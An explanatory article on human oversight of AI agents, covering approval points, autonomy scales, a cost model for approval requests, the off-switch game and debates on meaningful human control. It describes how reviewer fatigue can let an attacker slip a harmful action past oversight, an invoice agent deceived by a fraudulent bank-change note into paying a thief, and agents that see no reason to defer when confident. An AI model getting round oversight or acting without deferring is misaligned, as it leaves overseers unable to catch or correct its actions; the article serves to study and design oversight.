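# Human control over the plans and actions of AI agents

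## How an AI agent works and where a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, meaning software that acts on files, programs, websites or other systems. With the right tools, an agent can pay an unpaid invoice rather than just answer a question about it, as a chatbot would. Companies now use agents to write software, deal with customers and run office work. They therefore have to settle which steps an agent may take alone, which must wait for a person to decide, and what that person needs to see.

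Definitions of "AI agent" vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts from what most of them share, which is that an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

### The loop

Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces output such as text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, sends the model the user's instruction, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Each use of a tool is known as a tool call.

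Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, trace this pattern to early research, notably ReAct, which alternated a model's reasoning with actions and observations. They analyse an agent as a model, a harness, an environment and a user or institution that delegates authority. The distinction between model and harness matters for human control because the model's output changes nothing in the world until the harness runs it, and a request for approval goes just before that step.

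Suppose a company tells an agent to pay the supplier invoices that arrived this week and to write to suppliers where needed. The agent drafts a plan to read the mailbox, match each invoice to a purchase order, and pay the ones that match. It calls the email tool, which returns eleven invoices, one with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The plan has no step for this, so the agent revises it. The agent then edits the bank details in the supplier's record, sends the payments, emails the supplier to confirm, and reports to the finance manager that it has settled all eleven invoices.

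The agent's trace is the record of its plan, tool calls, results and commentary that the manager can read. It may include some of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts.

A note about new bank details is also a familiar kind of fraud, and if a thief wrote it, the agent has just paid the thief. The harm each step could do depends a good deal on its reversibility, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo its effects.

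| Step | What changes | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Nothing in the company's records, though text from outsiders now feeds into the agent's next steps | Nothing to undo |
| Match invoice to order | An entry in an internal ledger | Yes, cheaply |
| Change bank details | Where the next payment will go | Yes, until a payment goes out |
| Pay | Money leaves the company | Usually not without help from a bank or the recipient |
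| Write to the supplier | What an outsider has read and may act on | No; the company can only send a correction |

IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments, sending messages and permanently deleting data. The edit in the row on bank details is harder to classify. It takes a few seconds to reverse on its own, but if a payment follows, a mistake in the edit loses the money. A company that classifies each tool call separately as safe or unsafe will probably mark this one as safe.

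### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is easily confused with its autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides its own steps without a person's direction or consent.

IMDA uses a software engineering agent to show the difference between action-space and autonomy. One version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything, so it has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only if a person approves each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "agency" for roughly what IMDA means by action-space. It gives the more extreme example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which works through sums in the background all day with nobody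 watching.

Limiting an AI agent's reach (what it can do) does not limit its autonomy (what it can do without approval), or vice versa. If a company takes away its invoice agent's payment tool, the agent can no longer move money. But it can still edit hundreds of bank details overnight without approval, and the next time a clerk runs payments, the money will go to the accounts in those records. If the company keeps the payment tool but requires a person to approve each payment, the agent has less autonomy but the same reach, because it can still make any transfer it could before once someone approves it.

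An agent may also be able to take more actions than anyone has listed. Some agents use an ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard, and IMDA notes that such an agent can take any action a person could take with a computer and browser. Requiring a signature for the payment tool would not stop such an agent from making a payment through a bank's website open in another tab.

### Five points of control

A person can step in before the agent starts, when it has a plan, at a single tool call, while it runs, or after it has finished. A person who steps in later can generally see more but has less left to change.

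Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) arrived at a similar division in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 software developers. They found four forms of oversight: control set up in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time and review afterwards. Their scheme does not list approval of single actions as a separate form, but it is worth separating because it is the only point during a run when the agent stops if a person does not respond.

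A person can set limits before the agent starts, including its tools, permissions, spending ceilings and standing instructions. At this stage the person can still change everything but sees only settings, not actual invoices, so they have to anticipate what could go wrong. One developer in the interviews kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, which helps with dangers someone has already thought of. Some limits are stronger than others. IMDA prefers access controls that make a tool impossible to call over written instructions not to use it, which an agent may bypass or "forget". For the invoice agent, that would mean read-only access to supplier records, for example, instead of an instruction to take care with bank details.

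In plan approval, a person approves or edits the agent's intended steps before any of them runs. The finance manager sees a written list and can remove or add steps before anything has happened that would need repair. But the agent writes the plan before it has all the facts. "Pay the invoices that match" contains no account number, and the agent finds the change of bank only once it has opened the mail. If it then revises the plan, the manager hasn't approved the new version unless the harness sends it back for review.

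With action approval, a person consents to a single tool call before it runs. The manager can see the exact amount, account and date, and can refuse the call or ask for a different one. But the earlier calls have already run, and the request may show only the pending one. A payment to a supplier the company has used for ten years can look ordinary even if the agent replaced the account number two steps earlier.

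A checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person decides. The company might place one at every payment, at payments above some amount, or at any change of bank details. It can also hand decisions to an automated approver, a separate model or rule that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person.

In live monitoring, a person watches the trace as it grows and can pause, stop or redirect the agent. Stepping in does not undo actions the agent has already taken, and the agent carries on if the person does nothing. IMDA warns that the speed of agents makes it hard for overseers to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. For example, a person has no time to stop a transfer that goes through in a second unless someone has built in a delay.

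Reviewing an agent's work afterwards gives the manager the most information: the whole trace, the state of the ledger and perhaps a reply from the supplier. The manager can then correct the ledger, restore the old bank details and tighten the limits for next week, but the money has already gone. Software developers can review an agent's finished work before it has consequences. Those whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described going through an agent's changes file by file, much as they would review a colleague's code, and a change that fails such a review need never reach users. Findings about review from coding agents therefore apply only partly to payments.

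### Scales of automation

Engineers met the same question half a century ago, under water. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer's help. Nobody could yet build a fully autonomous machine for such work, so the practical issue was how much of it to hand over. Their answer included a scale of ten levels, which later writers usually reproduce in a shortened form:

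1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

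Level 5 is action approval, and level 6 is live monitoring with a built-in delay. The machine may do identical work at both levels. The only difference is that if the person doesn't respond, the machine keeps waiting at level 5 but acts once the delay ends at level 6.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the title of the original three-page table limits the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Others later applied it to whole systems, and Sheridan himself expressed surprise at how seriously people took the levels. An invoice agent takes dozens of such steps in a run. It might read mail at level 10 and pay at level 5, and a single number for the whole agent would hide that difference, which is what the finance manager wants to know.

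Johnson and colleagues also doubted that the levels form an order at all. If the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it is unclear who holds the power, even though fetching options seems a lesser job than choosing among them. This problem arises when an invoice agent shows the manager only the invoices it has flagged as doubtful.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) assigned separate levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A company using their model could let the agent read all the mail, match all the orders and propose which invoices to pay, but leave the paying to a clerk. They also observed that automation changes people's work as well as removing some of it. A clerk who used to match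 invoices now checks the machine's matches, which takes a different skill.

Johnson and colleagues thought even this left out how the person and the machine depend on each other. In their analysis of an approval step, the person relies on the machine for an action to approve, the reasoning behind it, and a level of confidence. A scale records that someone approves, but not whether that person had the means to judge. Sheridan's *Automation* divides a supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning, of which clicking "approve" is a small part.

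### Five roles for the user

The scale most often applied to today's agents is based on the user's role. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and they name five roles the user can have, one for each level of autonomy. To show that the role is a design choice, they keep an agent's model, tools and request the same (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and describe how the agent would behave at each level. The last column below applies their roles to the invoices.

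| User's role | Who plans | What the user can still change | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Everything; the agent acts only on request or with approval | A clerk handles the invoices and asks the agent to look up orders |
| Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan directly and can take over the agent's work at any time | The clerk keeps the foreign suppliers and gives the agent the rest |
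| Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over | The agent asks how to treat part deliveries |
| Approver | The agent | Answers when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action | The agent asks for a yes to a large payment |
| Observer | The agent | Nothing, apart from an emergency off-switch | The manager reads the log |

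The difference between a consultant and an approver is smaller than the table suggests. Both may see the plan, but the approver sees it only for information. In the report example, the agent asks a consultant what the report should look like, but asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked. The approver can say no and hear alternatives, but is answering a narrower question.

The same term can mean different things in different frameworks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, presents several autonomy scales, including one that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. In that scale, the "consultant" is the AI, in a fairly subordinate role. Morris and colleagues also tie higher autonomy to advances in capability, whereas Feng and colleagues argue that a very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.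 Feng and colleagues' view is more useful for questions of control because it treats autonomy as something the developer can decide.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five roles unchanged. IMDA cites them but lists only four degrees of human involvement. In the highest degree, the human reviews and approves every action the agent proposes, which is much less involvement than planning the work oneself.

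Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by running it on test tasks without help, then adding user involvement until it succeeds. Its autonomy level would depend on how much help it needed, and an agent that succeeded alone would count as fully autonomous. This test fits poorly with the rest of their proposal because it measures something close to capability and is a poor guide to how often an agent's developers have made it stop and ask.

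If a single click is all that separates an agent from a dangerous result, the agent carries much the same risk as one that needs no click, and a disengaged user may approve without looking. Most of what goes wrong is either approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as approval requests repeat, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation bias can set in even when requests are rare, and IMDA adds that it is strongest where the system has been reliable in the past.

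Researchers and companies can measure a reviewer's miss rate and an agent's override rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a human or automated reviewer lets through. The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that people reject or change. Companies can calculate the override rate from their logs, but a rate near zero is hard to interpret. If a finance manager approves almost every payment an agent proposes, the agent may be very good, or the manager may have stopped reading the proposals. To tell which, the company needs the miss rate, and so has to know which of the approved payments were bad.

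## When asking a person is worth the cost: a calculation

A finance manager's miss rate helps determine whether the agent should ask for approval at all. Each request takes some of the manager's time, and the manager may refuse a good payment, but the manager also stops some of the bad ones. Six quantities are enough to compare these drawbacks with the benefit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice example |
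|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the proposed action is harmful | 1% |
| L | Loss if a harmful action runs | Depends on the payment |
| d | Chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action (one minus the miss rate) | 80% or 13.6% |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's attention | $2 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer refuses a good action | 0 at first |
| B | Benefit lost when that happens | $50, once f is above 0 |

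If the agent asks before it pays, the manager catches a share d of the harmful payments, which saves p·d·L on average. The company spends c on every request, whether the payment is good or bad. It also loses B whenever the manager refuses a good payment, which happens with probability (1 − p)·f. So asking pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

A simpler version of this rule, standard for decades, assumes a reviewer who catches every fault and never refuses anything good. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this version to AI answers and recommends that a person review an answer when the chance of a fault exceeds c/L.

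Real reviewers are worse than that. With p at 1%, c at $2 and no wrong refusals, a manager who catches 80% of bad payments is worth asking about any payment where the loss could exceed $250. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the AI company's coding agent, describes an experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate the threshold is about $1,470. Asking about a possible $1,000 loss saves an average of $8 with the better reviewer and $1.36 with the worse one, and costs $2 either way. The difference shows how much the answer depends on d, although the testers were reading computer commands, so 13.6% is not an estimate of how finance managers perform.

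Wrong refusals raise both thresholds further. If the manager refuses 2% of good payments and each refusal costs the company a $50 early-payment discount, the thresholds become about $374 and $2,200. The company also still pays c when the manager approves without looking. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a mathematical model of an agent that can act or ask, includes a cost to the person for every question, even when they answer by trusting the agent.

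### Reversibility and the size of the loss

L should be the loss that remains after any repair. Suppose the invoice agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier who is due a $5,000 payment. If a clerk checks all changed details before the weekly payment run, finds 95% of the errors and spends $20 fixing each, the expected loss from a wrong edit is 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $5,000, or $269. That barely justifies asking a good reviewer about the edit when the agent makes it. If the agent pays the supplier a minute after the edit, the clerk can't catch the error in time, and L is the full $5,000.

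So L for the same edit depends on how soon a payment follows. The company can lower L, for example by holding payments to any newly changed account until the clerk has checked the change. The clerk's time costs money too, but the clerk can check a week of changes in one sitting.

### Each request makes the others less reliable

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A fall of that size would raise the threshold in the invoice example from about $1,180 to $4,000. Each of the requests that caused the fall may have seemed worth its $2 cost.

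In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to 20%. These figures can be used to estimate the rough cost of a trivial request. Suppose the manager is already past the limit and has 20 more requests to read, each with an expected loss of $50 (a 1% chance of losing $5,000). Adding a trivial request ahead of them lowers d by 0.02 for all 20, which costs 20 × $50 × 0.02, or $20. The trivial request then costs $22 instead of $2, and even with d at 0.8 it is worth making only if L exceeds $2,750.

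When the simulated reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. It is believable that reviewing fewer actions can stop more of the dangerous ones, but the best share to review could be quite different for a real manager.

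An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In the same simulation, a harmful action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the agent referred 88% of its routine actions, and never when it referred 26% of them. A thief who wants a false invoice approved might first send a few dozen ordinary ones.

When several agents share one person, a question from one agent can also delay the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that can look for missing information themselves or ask a shared manager. They proved that no method of scoring each task on its own can always rank the questions correctly. In one of their examples, the manager should answer the question about an urgent task A before the one about task B. Once a third task arrives that only the manager can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent will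 probably find its answer in the records and leave the manager free. They also found that agents tend to ask too often under a policy that ignores this congestion. The model assumes that the manager always answers correctly, so it accounts for waiting time but not fatigue.

An uncaught error can also spoil later steps, which is a reason to review more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. When the basic harm is 80% of the cost of a review, reviewing nothing would be cheapest if errors did not spread. When the model includes their spread, the cheapest policy leaves only 8% of actions unreviewed. The model assumes a reviewer who never tires or misses anything, so 8% is probably much too low for a real one. A manager with limited attention should focus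 on the actions where p·L is highest, counting damage to later steps in L. On that basis, the change of bank details should take priority over most of the payments.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule so far compares asking with going ahead, but an agent can also do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when a program should choose each of these three options. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft system that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

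Horvitz assigned a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The values below are invented for illustration.

| | User wants the appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If g is the probability that the user wants the appointment, then on average acting is worth g, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1g, and doing nothing is worth 0.9 − 0.4g. The program should pick the option with the highest value, so it should do nothing when g is below 20%, ask when g is between 20% and about 89%, and act when g is higher. If it couldn't ask, it should act when g is above about 64% and do nothing otherwise.

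The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is busy and any question is worth 0.2 less, the range for asking shrinks to between 60% and 67%, and the program acts on much weaker evidence. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back up. This hardly mattered for LookOut, since a wrong guess opened a calendar that the user could close. But if the designer of an agent that moves money accounts for the harm of interrupting people and not the harm of wrong actions, the agent will make payments without asking first whenever the manager is in a meeting.

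Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applied the same approach to robots that take instructions through a language model. He set the loss at 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. The loss for asking about an unsafe instruction is 2, because a person who insists may still get the robot to carry it out. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, these losses imply that the robot should go ahead only when the chance that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. It should refuse below 40% and ask in between. If the loss for carrying out an unsafe instruction were 100, the threshold for going ahead would be about 99%. In text-based tests with three small models, the system carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions.

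### The off-switch game

LookOut's designers decided when it would ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent that could bypass the person would do better by deferring. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the action's value to the human. The human knows that value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

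Suppose the invoice agent estimates a 75% chance that a payment will gain the company $60 and a 25% chance that it will lose $100. Paying at once is worth 0.75 × $60 − 0.25 × $100, or $20, on average. If the agent waits for a manager who always decides correctly, only good payments go through, so waiting is worth 0.75 × $60, or $45, on average. Waiting is worth $25 more than paying at once, even though the agent estimated that the payment was probably fine.

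Now let the manager make the wrong decision with some fixed probability, whether the payment is good or bad.

| Chance the manager errs | Value of waiting | Gain over paying at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $45 | $25 |
| 10% | $38 | $18 |
| 20% | $31 | $11 |
| 30% | $24 | $4 |
| 40% | $17 | −$3 |

The gain disappears when the manager errs about 36% of the time. The approval rule gives the same figures as the last column when p = 25%, L = $100, B = $60 and c = 0. An agent that shares the company's goals and estimates these numbers correctly will want to ask in exactly the cases where the company would want it to.

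Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They still thought a machine should not obey everyone, and gave the example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. They also showed that an agent has no reason to defer when it is certain. If the invoice agent is sure that a payment is good, asking a perfect manager won't improve the outcome, and asking a fallible one can only make it worse. They concluded that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective.

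The proof that deferring to a rational person never hurts depends on strong assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a critique of the result, examines three: that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational and that asking is free. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped another, that the person knows everything the agent knows. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

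| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person cannot see which code it has. Their best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. The pair do better, with an average of 1.75, if the agent runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. So it can be better not to ask, even when the person is perfectly rational. But if the agent tells the person which code it has, the person can approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. This gives companies a reason to try adding information to an approval request before removing the request. A manager who sees "new account number, changed today" next to the amount has a better chance of catching the fraud.

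### One plan or many actions

Approving a plan takes one review, while approving its n actions individually takes n. In the invoice example, reviewing each of the eleven payments costs $2 of attention, or $22 in total, while reading the plan might cost $5. If each payment has a 1% chance of losing $5,000, the expected loss across all eleven is $550.

A manager who catches 80% of bad payments saves $418 after the cost of the reviews. One who catches 13.6% saves about $53. Suppose that a fifth of the expected loss comes from faults visible in the plan, such as a missing step to match invoices with orders, and that the manager catches 80% of those. Plan approval then saves $83. The one-fifth share is a guess, but one careful reading of a plan can plausibly save more than eleven careless reviews. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans and only 3% of single requests, which suggests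 they read plans more closely, though people may also reject a plan because they would prefer another.

Approving a plan does not check what the agent learns or changes later. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three language models their own plans and checked whether they completed the steps in order. On three of the four sets of tasks, they did so in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. For plans of more than ten steps, the share was at most about 11%. Some departures were probably sensible reactions to new facts, but software that enforced the plan's structure raised success on simulated household tasks from 48% to 92%.

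Action approval can miss harm that builds up over several calls, as with the edited bank details, and it never covers a step the agent left out. If the agent doesn't match the invoices with orders, no approval request will show that it skipped this step.

A company can also schedule a few reviews during a run. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, proved that under their assumptions the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work goes on. They assume that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and that each review takes longer as the work piles up. This schedule suits the literature reviews and web pages on which they tested it, because the agent can revise earlier work after each review. Payments need a different schedule, because a review has to come before an irreversible step, even if it is the last step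 in the run.

### Where the rule fails

The rule requires a value for p, and companies rarely have a good one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the usual statistical shortcut that if no critical error turns up in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So 300 payments without a fraud are compatible with the 1% used above. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 such payments.

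An average p can also hide high-risk cases. If 20% of invoices with new bank details are fraudulent, it pays to ask about them above $12.50 with the better reviewer and above about $74 with the worse one. People may also disagree about what counts as harmful. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers may disagree by more or by less.

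Expected values are a poor guide when a single loss could be ruinous. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1,000, but a company has good reason to treat them differently if losing $1 billion would bankrupt it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses this by letting the agent proceed only if the expected loss is low and the probability of a large loss is also below a fixed limit. This helps, although someone still has to estimate a very small probability.

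L also depends on whose losses the company counts. If the agent sends a customer's medical file to the wrong address, the company may lose a few hundred dollars in staff time, while the customer loses privacy that money can't restore. A company that counts only its own losses will find that asking is not worthwhile, even if it makes no error in its arithmetic.

The worst case is an agent that estimates its own risk. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate what a user wanted, imagine the possible answers to a question and ask it only if the expected improvement outweighed the burden on the user. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, on tasks such as guessing games and choosing flights, but none of the tasks involved someone trying to deceive the model. Models also respond poorly to higher stakes.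 *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models decline to answer and raised the penalty for wrong answers. On hard questions, their average score fell well below zero, although they would have scored zero by declining every question.

The invoice agent pays a thief because it believes the note about new bank details, and the same belief makes it think the payment is safe. The more thoroughly it is fooled, the lower its estimate of p, so it doesn't ask. A rule in the harness that stops every payment to a recently changed account does not depend on that estimate.

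## Arguments over which decisions must stay with people

Several writers on human control would object if a company stopped asking its finance manager about payments as soon as software caught more bad ones at a lower cost, even though a comparison of expected losses would favor the change. Some think that handing over control creates risks that nobody can estimate one action at a time. Others want a person to answer for what the software does, however well it performs. They disagree about what that person should do, and most of them trust the approval of individual actions less than many companies do.

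### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want developers to rule out one kind of agent altogether. All four work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their argument has three premises:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the more risks it poses to people.
2. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance may be able to override human control.
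3. Full autonomy offers no clear benefit to set against this.

They conclude that developers should build only agents over which people keep some control.

To support its first premise, the paper examines how rising autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. It concludes that the risks to privacy, safety and security all grow. Efficiency could rise or fall, since an accurate agent saves time and an inaccurate one makes errors that take time to find. Safety is at risk because harmless steps can combine into a harmful result, and because people's guardrails have a fixed scope while the agent can keep creating processes outside it. The analysis draws on earlier research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, so it is a reasoned forecast rather than a count of harms.

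The second premise depends on what "fully autonomous" means, and the paper is inconsistent about this. It ranks agents on five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model runs a loop of steps using tools that people have supplied, as the invoice agent does. At the top level, the model creates and runs new code. Coding agents do this routinely, often in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes can't spread. The ranking therefore classes coding agents as fully autonomous but not the invoice agent, even though the invoice agent is the one that can send money to a thief.

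Zhu and Cai object to any single ladder of this sort. They think risk depends more on what an agent has authority to change, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the world. They propose "justified delegation" instead of a ban at the top of a ladder. Their rule of thumb is that people should widen an agent's reach only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that someone will detect failures and that recovery is safe.

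The objection weakens the ranking more than the argument. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes an agent confined to a sandbox. But that exclusion depends on whether the constraints hold, which someone has to check for each system.

One historical example used in this debate is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for a check by people who have a second source of information and time to consult it, but a manager looking at one line in an approval box may have neither.

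The third premise is the easiest to attack. Mitchell and colleagues report the view that highly autonomous AI could offset human error or help with climate change and hunger, and reply that people should keep some control even then. Other defenders of autonomy argue only for systems that behave well. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) discusses Riesen's moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, and objects that Riesen never said whose laws they would follow or how anyone would check that they did. The objection is fair, but the case for a ban would be weaker if someone found a way to check.

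### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support among scholars and policy-makers before anyone had defined it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a definition. It starts by observing that a person can be "in the loop" and still control very little, for example if the job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

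Their argument borrows from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for what they do if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is their own. When a machine carries out part of the action, it belongs to that process. So a person controls the machine in the sense that matters only if two conditions hold. The first, which they call tracking, is that the machine responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The second is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the machine.

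Whether a system tracks something depends on what it would have done if circumstances had been different. One example is image software that sorted wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. It was tracking snow rather than the type of animal, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

Tracing assigns responsibility the way people do for a drunk driver. The driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for it because they chose to drink before driving.

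Neither condition requires a person to approve anything while the machine runs. The machine may even track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. Others in the weapons debate wanted more. Asaro insisted that a person decide on each attack shortly before it starts, whereas Roorda thought NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks were enough. Companies face much the same choice between approving actions and approving plans.

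Both conditions are harder to meet when an agent writes its own sub-steps. The finance manager asked for this week's invoices to be paid and gave no thought to bank details. The agent itself added the step of updating them. To test tracking, the company can replay the task with one fact changed. If the agent updates the account and pays whether the note comes from the supplier or a thief, it is not tracking the most important fact, which is who sent the note. The test is easy to run, but somebody has to think of which fact to change.

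*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which every step passes when checked alone. An agent handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about supervising them and would have rejected the pattern, but no single refusal shows it. The agent tracked the immediate reasons for each action but missed her longer-term commitments. A test of tracking therefore has to cover whole runs as well as single tool calls.

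Tracing raises the question of who could have known. The manager may not have realised that the agent could edit supplier records. The vendor knew it could, but didn't know that this company pays within a minute of an edit. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes the same difficulty when an agent mistakenly buys something from an airline. The company that deployed the agent could have required approval, the user could have refused to delegate purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent, so each can blame the others.

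Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a partial answer. They argue that pilots have a duty to check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. By analogy, the manager should ask before the agent starts whether it can change where money goes, and the vendor should make sure that the question has a clear answer. With those duties assigned, tracing looks achievable for an agent that plans its own work. Tracking is harder because nobody can list in advance all the reasons that might bear on the agent's sub-steps.

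Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, raised a deeper problem, which is that some reasons apply to everyone. Nobody should pay a thief, so an agent that avoids paying thieves is not tracking the manager's reasons in particular, and we can't tell from tracking alone who is in control. Baum and colleagues reply that a person's role connects them to such reasons, since protecting the company's money is the finance manager's job but not a passer-by's. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody holds such a role. That limit seems reasonable inside a company, but it leaves out agents that answer to several people who want different things.

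### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the human overseer rather than the machine. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do that reliably only if they have causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know which action to take and when), self-control (they are able to go through with it) and fitting intentions (they want to).

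For the finance manager, causal power means that refusing a payment stops it. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing that the account number changed today. Self-control includes being able to stay attentive. Their example is monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means the manager would rather stop a bad payment than clear the queue before lunch.

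They add that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility. A manager who lacks knowledge or power may therefore be both a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame. People in that position seem to sense that they are less to blame. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. The study measured how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are.

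The main challenge to requiring human oversight comes from Green, whose work Sterz and colleagues discuss. Green found little evidence that people can supervise automated systems well. They accept wrong outputs and override right ones, so requiring oversight may mostly make a flawed system look respectable. It also seems odd to build software to outdo human experts and then appoint those experts to correct it. Sterz and colleagues answer that the evidence is mixed and that operators have caught machine errors in some studies.

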